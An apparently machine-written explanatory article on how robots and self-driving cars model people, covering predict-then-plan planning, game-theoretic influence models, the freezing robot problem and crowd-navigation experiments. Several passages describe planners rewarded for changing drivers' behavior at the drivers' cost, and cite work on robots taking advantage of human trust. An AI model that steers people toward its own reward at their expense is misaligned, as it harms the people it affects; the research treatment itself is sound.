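# Modeling humans as strategic agents or as noise: how AI systems plan around people

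## Ways a machine can model the people around it

A human model is the rule a machine uses to predict what a person will do. Engineers may write the rule by hand or fit it to recordings of people. Any machine that plans around people has one, even if the rule is only that everyone keeps moving as they were. Some researchers model people as moving obstacles with uncertain paths. Others model them as agents with their own goals who react to the machine, and some of these researchers also account for people's limited foresight and the way their habits change as they get used to the machine. Most of the early work concerned robots and self-driving cars. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes the obstacle view as the common assumption in the self-driving industry and argues against it on the grounds that drivers are approximately rational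 and a car's movements influence what they do.

Suppose a self-driving car needs to change lanes while a human driver comes up in the next lane. The car can merge or wait. The driver can yield, by slowing down to leave a gap, or hold speed. Each pair of choices gives each side a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that side.

| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
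| Car merges | car +10, driver −1 | car −100, driver −50 |
| Car waits | car 0, driver −1 | car 0, driver 0 |

The numbers are invented to represent a merge that saves the car some time, a crash that is terrible for both, and a driver who loses a second by slowing down. Neither side has a choice that is always best. The driver does better by yielding if the car merges (−1 against −50) and by holding speed if it waits (0 against −1). The car does better by merging if the driver yields and by waiting if the driver doesn't.

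The game above is related to Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other swerves. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, use a version with many turns, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing point. On each turn, both choose to go slow or fast, and whoever slows down to let the other pass loses time. The value of each turn depends on the values of the turns that could follow it, so the calculation uses a series of small payoff tables like the one above.

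### The merge as a two-player game

The mathematics uses three terms besides reward. The state is the situation at a given moment, which here means the position, speed and heading of both vehicles. An action is what an agent does in that state, such as steering or braking. A policy is a rule that turns what an agent has observed so far into an action. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) also uses a merging car as its running example. It models the next state as a function of the current state and both agents' actions, only one of which the car controls directly.

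Traditional robotics has one agent, which picks actions to collect as much reward as possible from a world that has no goals. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, replaces this with a game for two. The state $x$ covers the world, the robot and the human. The robot takes actions $u_R$, the human takes actions $u_H$, and each has a reward function:

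$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$$

The parameters $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ describe each side's priorities, such as how a driver trades speed against safety. Neither side necessarily knows the other's parameters. Each side tries to maximize its total reward over the interaction, $R_R$ for the car and $R_H$ for the human. Both reward functions depend on both actions, so the car cannot calculate the value of merging without predicting $u_H$.

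The two sides need not be opponents. If their reward functions were identical, the robot could compute one joint plan and carry out its own half. In the merge, the reward functions differ without being opposed. The car's reward is highest if it merges in front of a driver who yields, the driver's is highest if the car waits, and both are very low if they crash.

Dragan gives three reasons not to assume that the person solves this game and acts on the solution. The computation is intractable for realistic tasks. When the rewards differ, the game usually has several solutions, with no way to tell which one the person is using. People also don't make everyday decisions this way. A practical human model is therefore an approximation, and its designer has to choose what to simplify.

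### Responses, equilibria and influence

A best response is the action that gives a person the highest reward, taking the machine's action as fixed:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

The driver's best response to a merge is to yield, and to a waiting car it is to hold speed. A planner can put this prediction inside its own optimization and look for the action that turns out best once the person has responded:

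$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R(x, u_R, u_H^*(u_R))$$

That is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower responds, so the leader can plan for the response. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described firms competing this way in 1934. If the car in the example leads, it will merge. This reasoning holds only if the driver sees the merge in time to react and hasn't already committed to holding speed.

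A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The merge has two obvious ones: the car merges and the driver yields, or the car waits and the driver holds speed. In a third, both randomize (the car merges one time in fifty and the driver yields ten times in eleven). *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds the same pattern when a father and daughter wait to cross a road in front of an autonomous vehicle. So the equilibrium concept alone does not predict what the driver will do. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that choosing between "I yield, you go" and the reverse takes extra assumptions about conventions or precedence.

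Influence is a change in a person's behavior, caused by the machine's actions, that raises the machine's reward. Sagheb and colleagues define it by comparison with a baseline. A new robot policy is influential if it earns more expected reward than the old one and the person behaves differently in response. Suppose that in the baseline a car waits and a human driver holds speed. If the car merges instead and makes the driver yield, gaining 10 in reward, the merge counts as influence, even though the driver loses 1. The definition applies whether the person gains or loses, but it excludes changes in behavior that don't benefit the machine.

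Manipulation is influence that works covertly or bypasses a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Robotics papers often use the word more loosely. Sagheb and colleagues, for example, use "manipulating the human's behavior" to mean influence in general, including a car merging in plain view.

### What "strategic rather than stochastic" runs together

People who want machines to take human reactions seriously sometimes say that humans are strategic rather than stochastic. This combines three separate questions: whether a person's action is random, whether it depends on what the machine does, and whether the person reasons about the machine.

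The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry has an example that shows the difference between noise and a strategic agent. A traveler must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one has a 10% chance of a fatal rockfall, and one has a 20% chance of a fatal cobra bite. The traveler only has to compare the odds, because the rocks and snakes don't respond to which bridge the traveler prefers. Now suppose an armed pursuer on the far bank is trying to guess the choice. The safe bridge is the obvious place to wait, which is a reason to avoid it, and the pursuer can see that too. The pursuer adds anticipation to a problem that already involved randomness, and the traveler may now do well to choose at random in order to be hard to predict.

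A person's behavior can depend on the machine's action even when the person isn't reasoning about the machine. A driver who brakes by reflex when a car cuts in responds without thinking about the other car, much as a rock moves when somebody kicks it.

Planning software differs in whether its forecasts of people depend on what the machine does. Predict-then-plan software first forecasts what people will do, as if the machine's own action made no difference, and then plans around that forecast. Conditional prediction forecasts how a person would respond to each action the machine might take. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes predict-then-plan as the traditional method. It reports that cars drive more aggressively when forecasts are conditioned on the car's own plan, and more reactively when they are not.

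The dependence is hard to learn from recordings. Rahmani and colleagues warn that models trained to forecast several vehicles jointly learn correlations in the data, which may not match how drivers would react if the car did something new. If human drivers mostly merge after someone has left a gap, most merges in the recordings will involve another driver yielding. A model fit to them could then predict that drivers will yield even when the car merges where there is no gap.

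#### Random and responsive at once

The most widely used model of a fallible person answers yes to both randomness and dependence. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, means choosing better actions more often but not always. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, write it for a person who follows the robot's lead:

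$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_H(x, u_R, u_H)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta R_H(x, u_R, u')}}$$

(Their version has an integral over continuous trajectories where this one has a sum over separate actions.) The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the person approaches a perfect optimizer. For the merge, the formula reduces to

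$$P(\text{yield} \mid \text{merge}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-49\beta}} \qquad P(\text{yield} \mid \text{wait}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the driver yields about 92% of the time if the car merges and about 49% of the time if it waits. Neither outcome is certain, but the car's choice changes the probability of yielding by more than 40 percentage points. A model of a person can therefore be both strategic and stochastic. The dispute that matters for planning is mostly about whether to condition predictions of the person's behavior on the car's own action, $u_R$.

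#### Reasoning about the machine

The best-response driver needs to know only what the car is about to do. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) call even this a very strong assumption, because it gives the person access to the robot's future plan. The assumption is appealing because it prevents an endless regress in which the driver reasons about the car reasoning about the driver.

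Another way to stop the regress is to cap its depth. In level-k reasoning, as Rahmani and colleagues describe it, a level-0 driver follows a simple habit such as keeping the current speed, a level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on. Above level 0, a driver's choice depends on how they assume the other driver reasons, and that assumption may be wrong. *ReWAM* (2026), a driving system, uses this hierarchy because computing a full joint equilibrium is too slow for real-time driving. Level-k is one form of bounded rationality, the pursuit of goals with limited foresight, memory, attention or computation.

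A person can also reason about the machine without responding to its action. Tian and colleagues include a model in which the human leads, assuming the car will make its own best response. This driver expects the car to wait if the driver holds speed (a payoff of 0 for the driver) and to merge if the driver yields (−1). The driver therefore leans toward holding speed whatever the car is doing. With the same $\beta$ of 0.05, the chance of yielding stays at 49% even if the car starts to merge. This driver can fairly be called strategic, but it would be dangerous for a car to merge on the assumption that a strategic driver will yield.

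A machine can also model people as reasoning about the machine's goals. Dragan models people who infer a robot's goals from how it moves. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) compares several assumptions a robot might make about such a person: that they already know its objective, that it can teach them any objective, that they learn its objective while aware that the robot knows they are unsure, or that they learn its objective while trusting the robot to behave as if they already knew it. The last assumption is a deliberate simplification, since real people are not completely rational.

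The table sorts the main human models by their answers.

| Human model | Random? | Depends on the machine's action? | Reasons about the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle with a forecast path | Usually | No | No |
| Noisily rational person in isolation | Yes | No | No |
| Worst case | No probabilities: any feasible action counts | Yes, with the most harmful reply | Acts like an opponent |
| Best-responding follower | No | Yes | Knows its plan, nothing more |
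| Noisily rational follower | Yes | Yes | Knows its plan, nothing more |
| Noisily rational leader | Yes | No | Yes, predicts its response |
| Level-k reasoner (k above 0) | Not in the basic version | Only through what the person expects | Yes, to a fixed depth |
| Nash player | Only in a mixed equilibrium | Only through what the person expects | Yes, with no limit on depth |
| Learned conditional predictor | Either | Yes | Left open |
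| Person with a latent strategy | Either | Yes, including its past actions | Left open |

Tian and colleagues use "human-in-isolation" for people who pursue goals but ignore the robot. The worst-case model comes from safety engineering, which guards against anything the person could physically do. A latent strategy is a hidden, changeable feature of a person, such as caution or trust, that shapes how they respond. In the version Sagheb and colleagues describe, a driver might start out aggressive but turn defensive after a car has cut in a few times, and so react differently to the same merge later.

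The table doesn't distinguish theory-of-mind models, which explain a person's actions by goals and beliefs, from black-box models, which only fit behavior by mapping situations directly to actions, without representing goals. Swamy and colleagues compare the two in a driving simulation, giving both the robot's plan as input. A black-box model can therefore still be responsive, meaning that its predictions of a person's actions depend on what the robot plans to do, and a theory-of-mind model can describe someone who ignores the machine.

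### Where an assistant fits

The same scheme covers chatbots. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, model a conversation as a game in which the AI's actions are its next words or sentences, or operations it carries out online. The human's actions are prompts, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and things done elsewhere, such as making a purchase. In their example, a child asks for help making food, and the chatbot suggests putting a bowl in the microwave. This advice is harmless if the child picks a ceramic bowl but dangerous if the child picks a metal one, so its safety depends on how the child responds.

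Bajcsy and Fisac include the person's current beliefs and intentions in the state, which makes it harder to observe than the state on a road. A car can measure a driver's speed, but an assistant has to infer what a user believes and intends from what the user types, while its own replies are changing both.

Recent work on language models also uses payoff tables. In *Safety Game* (2025), the assistant chooses among a small set of candidate replies, and the user's strategy is what they might do after each one, such as using the information safely or misusing it. The assistant can't see the user's intentions, so it assigns each reply a probability, aiming for a mix that should work whether the user is benign or hostile. *GTAlign* (2025) treats the exchange as a sequence of moves. When a question is vague, the assistant gets a payoff of 1 for answering directly and 0 for asking the user to clarify.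 But a clarifying question can make the user more cooperative, after which both sides can reach a payoff of 3. The leader in the merge reasons the same way, considering how an action affects what the other side does next. The payoffs in *GTAlign* have less empirical support, though. Sadigh fits a driver's reward function to data from people in a driving simulator, whereas in *GTAlign* the language model fills in the table itself when a message arrives, including the user's payoffs.

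## The case for treating people as unpredictable obstacles

Predict-then-plan is the oldest approach to moving a robot among people. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study before 2010 used it, starting with museum tour-guide robots in the 1990s. New systems still work this way, with good reason. The main objection is that a robot built this way tends to stop moving or take dangerous detours in a dense crowd.

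### From forecast to path

The planner starts by tracking each person for a few seconds and extending the track into the future. The simplest forecast is constant velocity, in which everyone keeps their current speed and direction. More elaborate forecasts come from neural networks trained on recordings of pedestrians. The system in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) tracks a pedestrian for 3.2 seconds before making its first forecast.

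Because people turn and change speed, the forecast also needs a measure of its own uncertainty. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which keeps a best guess of a person's position and velocity, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that measures how far off the guess could be. Between observations, the matrix changes like this:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^\top + Q$$

Here $A$ advances the person's estimated state by one time step, which turns an error in velocity into an error in position, and $Q$ adds uncertainty because the person may speed up or turn. With a constant-velocity forecast, uncertainty about position keeps growing until the next observation. Suppose the estimate of a pedestrian's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 meters per second in each direction. Four seconds ahead, that error alone gives a standard deviation of 1.2 meters in position in each direction, and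 the circle with a 95% chance of containing the pedestrian has a radius of 2.9 meters.

The planner next looks for the cheapest path $f^R$, which usually means the fastest, that keeps the probability of a collision below a limit $\delta$:

$$\min_{f^R} \; \text{cost}(f^R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{collision} \mid f^R) \le \delta$$

Engineers call this limit a chance constraint. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) turns it into deterministic constraints, which a path either meets or fails. The robot carries out the first step of the path, observes everyone again and replans. In each round of planning, it uses the same forecast of people's movements for every path it might take.

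The worst-case version uses no probabilities. It computes a person's forward reachable set, which contains every position the person could physically reach by a given time, and the robot's path must avoid the whole set. For a pedestrian who can move at 2 meters per second, the set four seconds ahead is a circle with a radius of 8 meters, more than seven times the area of the 95% circle above. A path that avoids the set is safe from a hostile pedestrian as well as a careless one, but such a path may not exist. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a pedestrian at a zebra crossing with two automated vehicles approaching, where conventional reachable sets are so large that neither vehicle can proceed.

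The probabilistic version fails when the forecast is confident and wrong. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose model has a person walking toward one of two goals, when the person is really walking straight between them. As a compromise, the paper rules out actions with very low probability under the model and treats the rest as equally likely. The resulting region is smaller than the full reachable set and depends less on exact probabilities. Other designers keep the worst case as a backup. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), for example, always keeps a verified emergency maneuver in reserve.

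### The advantages of a forecast that ignores the robot

A planner of this kind needs to know very little about people. A constant-velocity forecast uses positions and velocities, and a simple reachable set needs only a position and a top speed. Neither requires a reward function, a value for $\beta$ or a theory of how people reason about robots, so the planner can't get those wrong. Crude forecasts may also be good enough. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) reports that a real robot, tested in a lab, performed indistinguishably with constant-velocity forecasts and with a neural network's.

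This approach also takes little computation. The forecasting network in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) has only 5,800 parameters and runs in under 10 milliseconds. The planner then searches only the robot's paths. Planning for everyone jointly is much harder. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) count $8^{nT}$ possibilities when each of $n$ people can step in any of eight directions at each of $T$ time steps. For five people and ten steps, that is more than $10^{45}$. Practical joint planners need approximations to avoid searching them all.

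Probably the best argument is that the robot's plan never relies on a person giving way, which matters when a pedestrian is looking at a phone or deliberately blocking the robot. Even a leading critic of the obstacle view accepts part of this argument. In the doctoral thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) rejects plans that assume everyone will yield to the robot, because they would make it obnoxious, overaggressive and potentially dangerous.

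Treating people as unpredictable obstacles also makes safety margins easier to check. A popular method, conformal prediction, compares past forecasts with what people actually did and picks a safety radius large enough to have covered, say, 95% of the errors. This coverage is guaranteed to carry over to new encounters if they are statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people adjust to the robot, so a new robot plan changes how they move and breaks the guarantee. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because new recordings change the radius, which changes the robot's behavior and makes the recordings out of date.

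Both papers propose repairs, as does *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025). Its method repeatedly adjusts the margin and the robot's behavior, and the paper gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two or three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. All three repairs take people's reactions into account, which the obstacle view was meant to avoid. A worst-case set doesn't have this problem because its guarantee depends only on physical limits.

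### The merge with a fixed forecast

In the merge example, suppose recordings show that drivers leave a gap for a waiting car 5% of the time. A predict-then-plan car uses the same 5% whether it merges or waits, so merging is worth

$$0.05 \times 10 - 0.95 \times 100 = -94.5$$

Waiting is worth 0, so the car waits. It makes the same forecast for every driver that follows, so it keeps waiting, however long the queue, until a large enough gap happens to open. With these payoffs, merging is worthwhile only if the chance that the driver yields is above 10/11, or about 91%.

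The 5% figure may accurately describe how drivers treat a car that waits, but it is weak evidence of how they treat one that starts to merge, and more recordings of waiting cars wouldn't fix this.

But a wrong forecast can still lead to the right decision. If 80% of drivers would brake for a merging car, the 5% forecast is off by 75 percentage points, yet merging is still worth −12 and the car is right to wait. The obstacle view leads to a serious mistake here only if drivers yield very reliably, or if waiting is much worse than the payoff table shows.

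### The freezing robot problem

A robot that treats people as unpredictable obstacles can get stuck in a crowd. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem, in which the planner rates every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough. The robot then stops or takes unnecessary detours, even though a path usually exists.

Growing uncertainty is the obvious explanation. In the example above, the 95% circle for one pedestrian covers 27 square meters after four seconds, so a few such circles fill a room. Many researchers therefore tried to shrink the circles by modeling how individuals walk in more detail, or by capping the uncertainty, reasoning that the robot would soon replan anyway.

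Trautman argues that this can't work in general. The planner picks the path with the lowest expected cost, given observations $z$ of the $n$ people and their possible trajectories $f^1, \dots, f^n$:

$$J(f^R) = \int c(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\; p(f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z)\; df^1 \cdots df^n$$

The cost $c$ combines the length of the path with penalties for collisions. If the forecasts are perfect, every person's trajectory $\bar f^i$ is known in advance, so the integral disappears and the cost is $c(f^R, \bar f^1, \dots, \bar f^n)$. The floor area is fixed, so the cost of even the best path rises as more people occupy it. Any uncertainty spreads their predicted positions over more of the floor and raises the cost further. Better individual forecasts therefore raise the density at which the robot freezes, but it still freezes in a dense enough crowd.

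In this argument, a "perfect" forecast is one that would be correct if nobody reacted to the robot, because the trajectories are fixed before the robot chooses its path. If several people walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, the forecast is correct under that assumption to show no gap between them, but real pedestrians would often move apart. Trautman shows recorded examples of a group doing this for a person walking the other way.

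Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together, as members of one crowd:

$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \psi(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n) \prod_{i \in \{R, 1, \dots, n\}} p(f^i \mid z)$$

The product on the right contains the separate forecasts, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor $\psi$ lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two agents come close together. For two agents a distance $d$ apart, it multiplies the probability by $1 - \alpha e^{-d^2/2h^2}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect and $h$ its range. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own part, so it can plan to go through a gap that doesn't exist yet, expecting both sides to make room. If a person keeps coming, new observations outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around.

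### The cafeteria experiments

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this idea in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 meters through lunchtime crowds. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, but the planner received only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The team attempted about 800 runs over roughly three months and collected 488. Diners barely noticed the first version, so the researchers built the robot up to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

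An operator stayed within a few meters of the robot. If the robot came within 1 meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding the other, the operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe. The researchers compared a noncooperative predict-then-plan robot with two versions of the joint model. One assumed each diner had a single known destination, and the other allowed for several possible destinations.

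The overall results favor cooperation by a wide margin, but the noncooperative planner happened to face denser crowds. Of its 126 runs, 58 fell in the four densest of eight density bands, compared with 21 of 108 for the multiple-goal planner. The last column of the table corrects for this by weighting each planner's failure rate in each band by the share of the noncooperative planner's runs in that band.

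| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe at matched density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, single goal | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Cooperative, multiple goals | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The correction reduces the multiple-goal planner's advantage from more than threefold to twofold. This estimate is rough because some bands contain only a few runs. Neither planner had an unsafe run in the emptiest band, and the multiple-goal planner failed in all five of its runs in the two densest bands. In every band between these, the multiple-goal planner did better than the noncooperative planner.

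Trautman and colleagues attribute many of the noncooperative planner's failures to wall-hugging. The planner predicted no free space in the middle of the crowd, so it kept the robot near the edges of the test area, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid collisions.

They also tested a simpler reactive planner, which drove straight toward the goal at up to 0.3 meters per second. It predicted people's movements only half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop, and chose the fastest speed that looked safe. It was designed to have no unsafe runs, and it had none. But its travel times rose faster than linearly with crowd density, and above 0.55 people per square meter it stopped moving. At most densities, the multiple-goal planner was nearly as fast as human operators driving the robot remotely.

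The reactive obstacle planner is the best of the four automatic planners if only safety matters and the robot can wait for the lunch rush to end. The researchers deliberately let it move only forward, which made it a weak competitor on speed. The nearby operator probably also affected how diners behaved, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Better avoidance without a model of cooperation

Some roboticists reply that a robot can avoid most freezing by looking ahead, without people's cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where nearby pedestrians will be a moment later and identifies those whose movement could trap the robot. It draws a zone around their predicted positions and turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids the zone, passing behind people where possible. In simulation, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot from 3 meters away and then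 stopped in front of it. The robot never froze when using Frozone, but it froze every time with each of three rival methods. When the pedestrian started 4 meters away, the rivals froze in 81% to 100% of attempts and Frozone in none.

A second system from the same group, *DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020), learns to avoid people by trial and error in simulation, with pedestrian forecasts as one input. The researchers tested it by making three or four pedestrians appear suddenly in front of the robot. When they appeared 1 to 1.5 meters away, DenseCAvoid froze 5% of the time, compared with 33% and 53% for versions without forecasts. Below 1 meter, every version froze every time, partly because the designers had limited how fast the robot could turn.

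These results show that earlier planners froze unnecessarily, but the evidence about crowds is weaker. The Frozone freezing rates come from encounters with a single pedestrian. In a simulated corridor with 15 people, Frozone reached the goal without a collision in only 60% of attempts, compared with 10% to 40% for its rivals. Above one person per square meter, it switches to a separate learned policy. In the *Frozone* paper, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues concede that they can't eliminate freezing without human cooperation, and that their real-world tests were easier because people generally cooperate.

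It is also unclear whether learned systems avoid modeling cooperation. A robot trained among simulated people who make way for it can learn to rely on people stepping aside, even if nobody programmed it to. Trautman and Patel warn that simulated people are often too accommodating. One of their own planners had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs among recorded pedestrians, and a leading learned planner showed the same pattern. Recordings have the opposite flaw, because recorded pedestrians can't make room for the robot.

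### Crowd navigation in 2025 and 2026

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for dense crowds. Its learned planner has no explicit model of cooperation. It receives the positions and velocities of the nearest pedestrians, in order of distance, and a few summary measures of the crowd. In a simulated 3-by-3-meter arena with 21 pedestrians, or 2.33 per square meter, it reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs and spent less than 1% of the time frozen. ORCA, a standard method that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions, did so in 74.8% of runs, even though it had exact positions and velocities for the whole crowd.

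This is good evidence that a robot can keep moving at high densities without an explicit model of cooperation. However, the robot still collided or failed to arrive in about one run in seven, and the pedestrians in the test followed programmed rules. In Zhang and colleagues' list of earlier learned planners, most controlled tests were at or below 0.4 people per square meter, and many were at 0.1. In the cafeteria, the noncooperative planner already failed more than half the time at around 0.3, so much of the earlier success came from crowds too thin to cause the problem.

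Ordinary navigation software still struggles in crowds. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested Nav2, a widely used package, in a simulated factory with up to 50 pedestrians. Nav2 had no collisions with 10 pedestrians but about 2.5 per run with 50, when it couldn't find a way through dense clusters in time. The average density was only 0.04 people per square meter, but an average doesn't show how tightly people cluster in particular places.

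Trials in public places are more encouraging, but small. The robot in *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) traveled through a subway station, a shopping mall and an outdoor gym. People in the gym often blocked its way and didn't cooperate, and the robot turned aside to let them pass. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that aligns its path with the flow of the crowd. The robot crossed a busy science museum 20 times, often among about 10 people, and the researchers saw no collisions or freezing. For safety, a supervisor held the robot's handle throughout, so visitors may have made room for the supervisor rather than the robot.

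## The case for treating people as rational agents who respond

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that a self-driving car changes what other drivers do, whether or not its planner accounts for the change. Even a car waiting beside a lane has an effect, since drivers hold their speed when nobody cuts in. A car that first predicts what other drivers will do and then plans around them can't plan how it will influence them. The paper proposes predicting how a driver would respond to each plan the car might follow, treating the driver as someone with goals who chooses the best available response.

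### One optimization inside another

In the full game between a car and a driver, each tries to influence the other. The 2016 paper simplifies this by assuming that the driver extrapolates the car's movements briefly into the future and responds to them, without trying to influence the car. Let $\mathbf{u}_R$ be the car's steering and acceleration over the next few time steps, $\mathbf{u}_H$ the driver's, and $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ the driver's best response to $\mathbf{u}_R$. The planner solves the earlier Stackelberg problem with whole plans instead of single actions. For each plan it considers for the car, it finds the driver's best response.

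The model also assumes that the driver extrapolates correctly, so $\mathbf{u}_R$ here is the car's actual plan. The doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), which covers this work in detail, justifies the assumption by keeping the plans short.

In the merge example, the driver loses 1 by yielding to a merge and 50 by holding speed, so the driver yields and merging is worth +10 to the car. The predict-then-plan car calculated the value of the same merge as −94.5.

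The +10 value assumes a driver who never makes a mistake. If the driver is noisily rational, as described earlier, with $\beta = 0.05$, they yield to a merge 92% of the time, and merging is worth only about +1.3. If $\beta$ is below about 0.047, the car should wait. Merging is therefore the better choice in this example only if the driver is very reliable as well as responsive.

The nested problem also settles which equilibrium to plan for. The merge has three Nash equilibria, and a car that moves first can pick the one with the highest payoff for it. The model assumes only that people react sensibly to a car they can see, which is easier than solving a game in their heads but may still be too much for a tired or distracted driver.

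### Finding a plan while driving

A planner could try thousands of plans and calculate the driver's best reply to each, but that would be slow. Sadigh instead starts with one plan and improves it by small steps, using the gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the car's reward fastest:

$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

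The last term is the influence term, and a predict-then-plan car sets it to zero. It requires knowing how the driver's best reply shifts when the car's plan shifts slightly. At the best reply, no small change in the driver's actions improves the driver's reward, so $\partial R_H / \partial \mathbf{u}_H = 0$. Differentiating this condition with respect to the car's plan gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\, \partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

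Suppose $u_R$ measures how sharply the car cuts in, $u_H$ measures how hard the driver brakes, and the driver's reward is $-u_H^2 - (u_R - u_H)^2$. The driver dislikes braking but also dislikes braking too little. The formula gives $-(-4)^{-1} \times 2 = 0.5$, so for each extra unit of cutting in, the driver brakes half a unit harder.

The car replans after every step, as a predict-then-plan robot does, and this replanning can make up for a poor model of the human. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people shared a route-planning task with a simulated robot. The robot assumed they would follow the best joint plan, but they often had a different plan. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed its plan after each target the person reached than when it kept its original plan.

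### Learning what drivers want

The planner needs the driver's reward function but can't observe it directly, so it must infer the function from how people drive. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning. Sadigh writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r_H = w \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H)$. The features cover distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car.

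The method assumes drivers are noisily rational, and the learning algorithm looks for the weights $w$ that make the recordings most probable. For example, if a driver often slows down to keep a large gap, the weight on closeness must be large compared with the weight on speed. The model doesn't need a separate $\beta$, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes, so they are a limited basis for a model of drivers in general.

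### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car seen from above on a screen. The control condition rewarded the automated car for ordinary driving goals such as speed and avoiding collisions. The experimental conditions added a reward for having a particular effect on the person.

| Desired effect | What the car did | Measured result |
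|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Merged in front | Significantly lower speed |
| Move the driver left or right | Blocked two lanes | Significant shift in the intended direction |
| Let the driver cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Significantly more drivers went first |

The differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 in every comparison), although real drivers did not behave exactly like the simulated driver the planner expected.

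Dragan presents the study as evidence that a responsive model outperforms a baseline that treats people as obstacles. In the thesis, however, the conditions differ in what the car was rewarded for, so the study mainly shows that a car can influence drivers in a chosen direction. It is weaker evidence that a responsive model gets the car to its destination sooner. Sadigh and colleagues offer a simulated lane change as evidence for that claim. The car merges ahead of the driver when it expects the driver to brake, but behind when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

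Neither result shows what it is like to share the road with such a car. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes also measuring how safe people feel, how much effort the encounter takes and how they rate the other car's driving, using encounters between pairs of human drivers as the baseline.

### Behaviors nobody programmed

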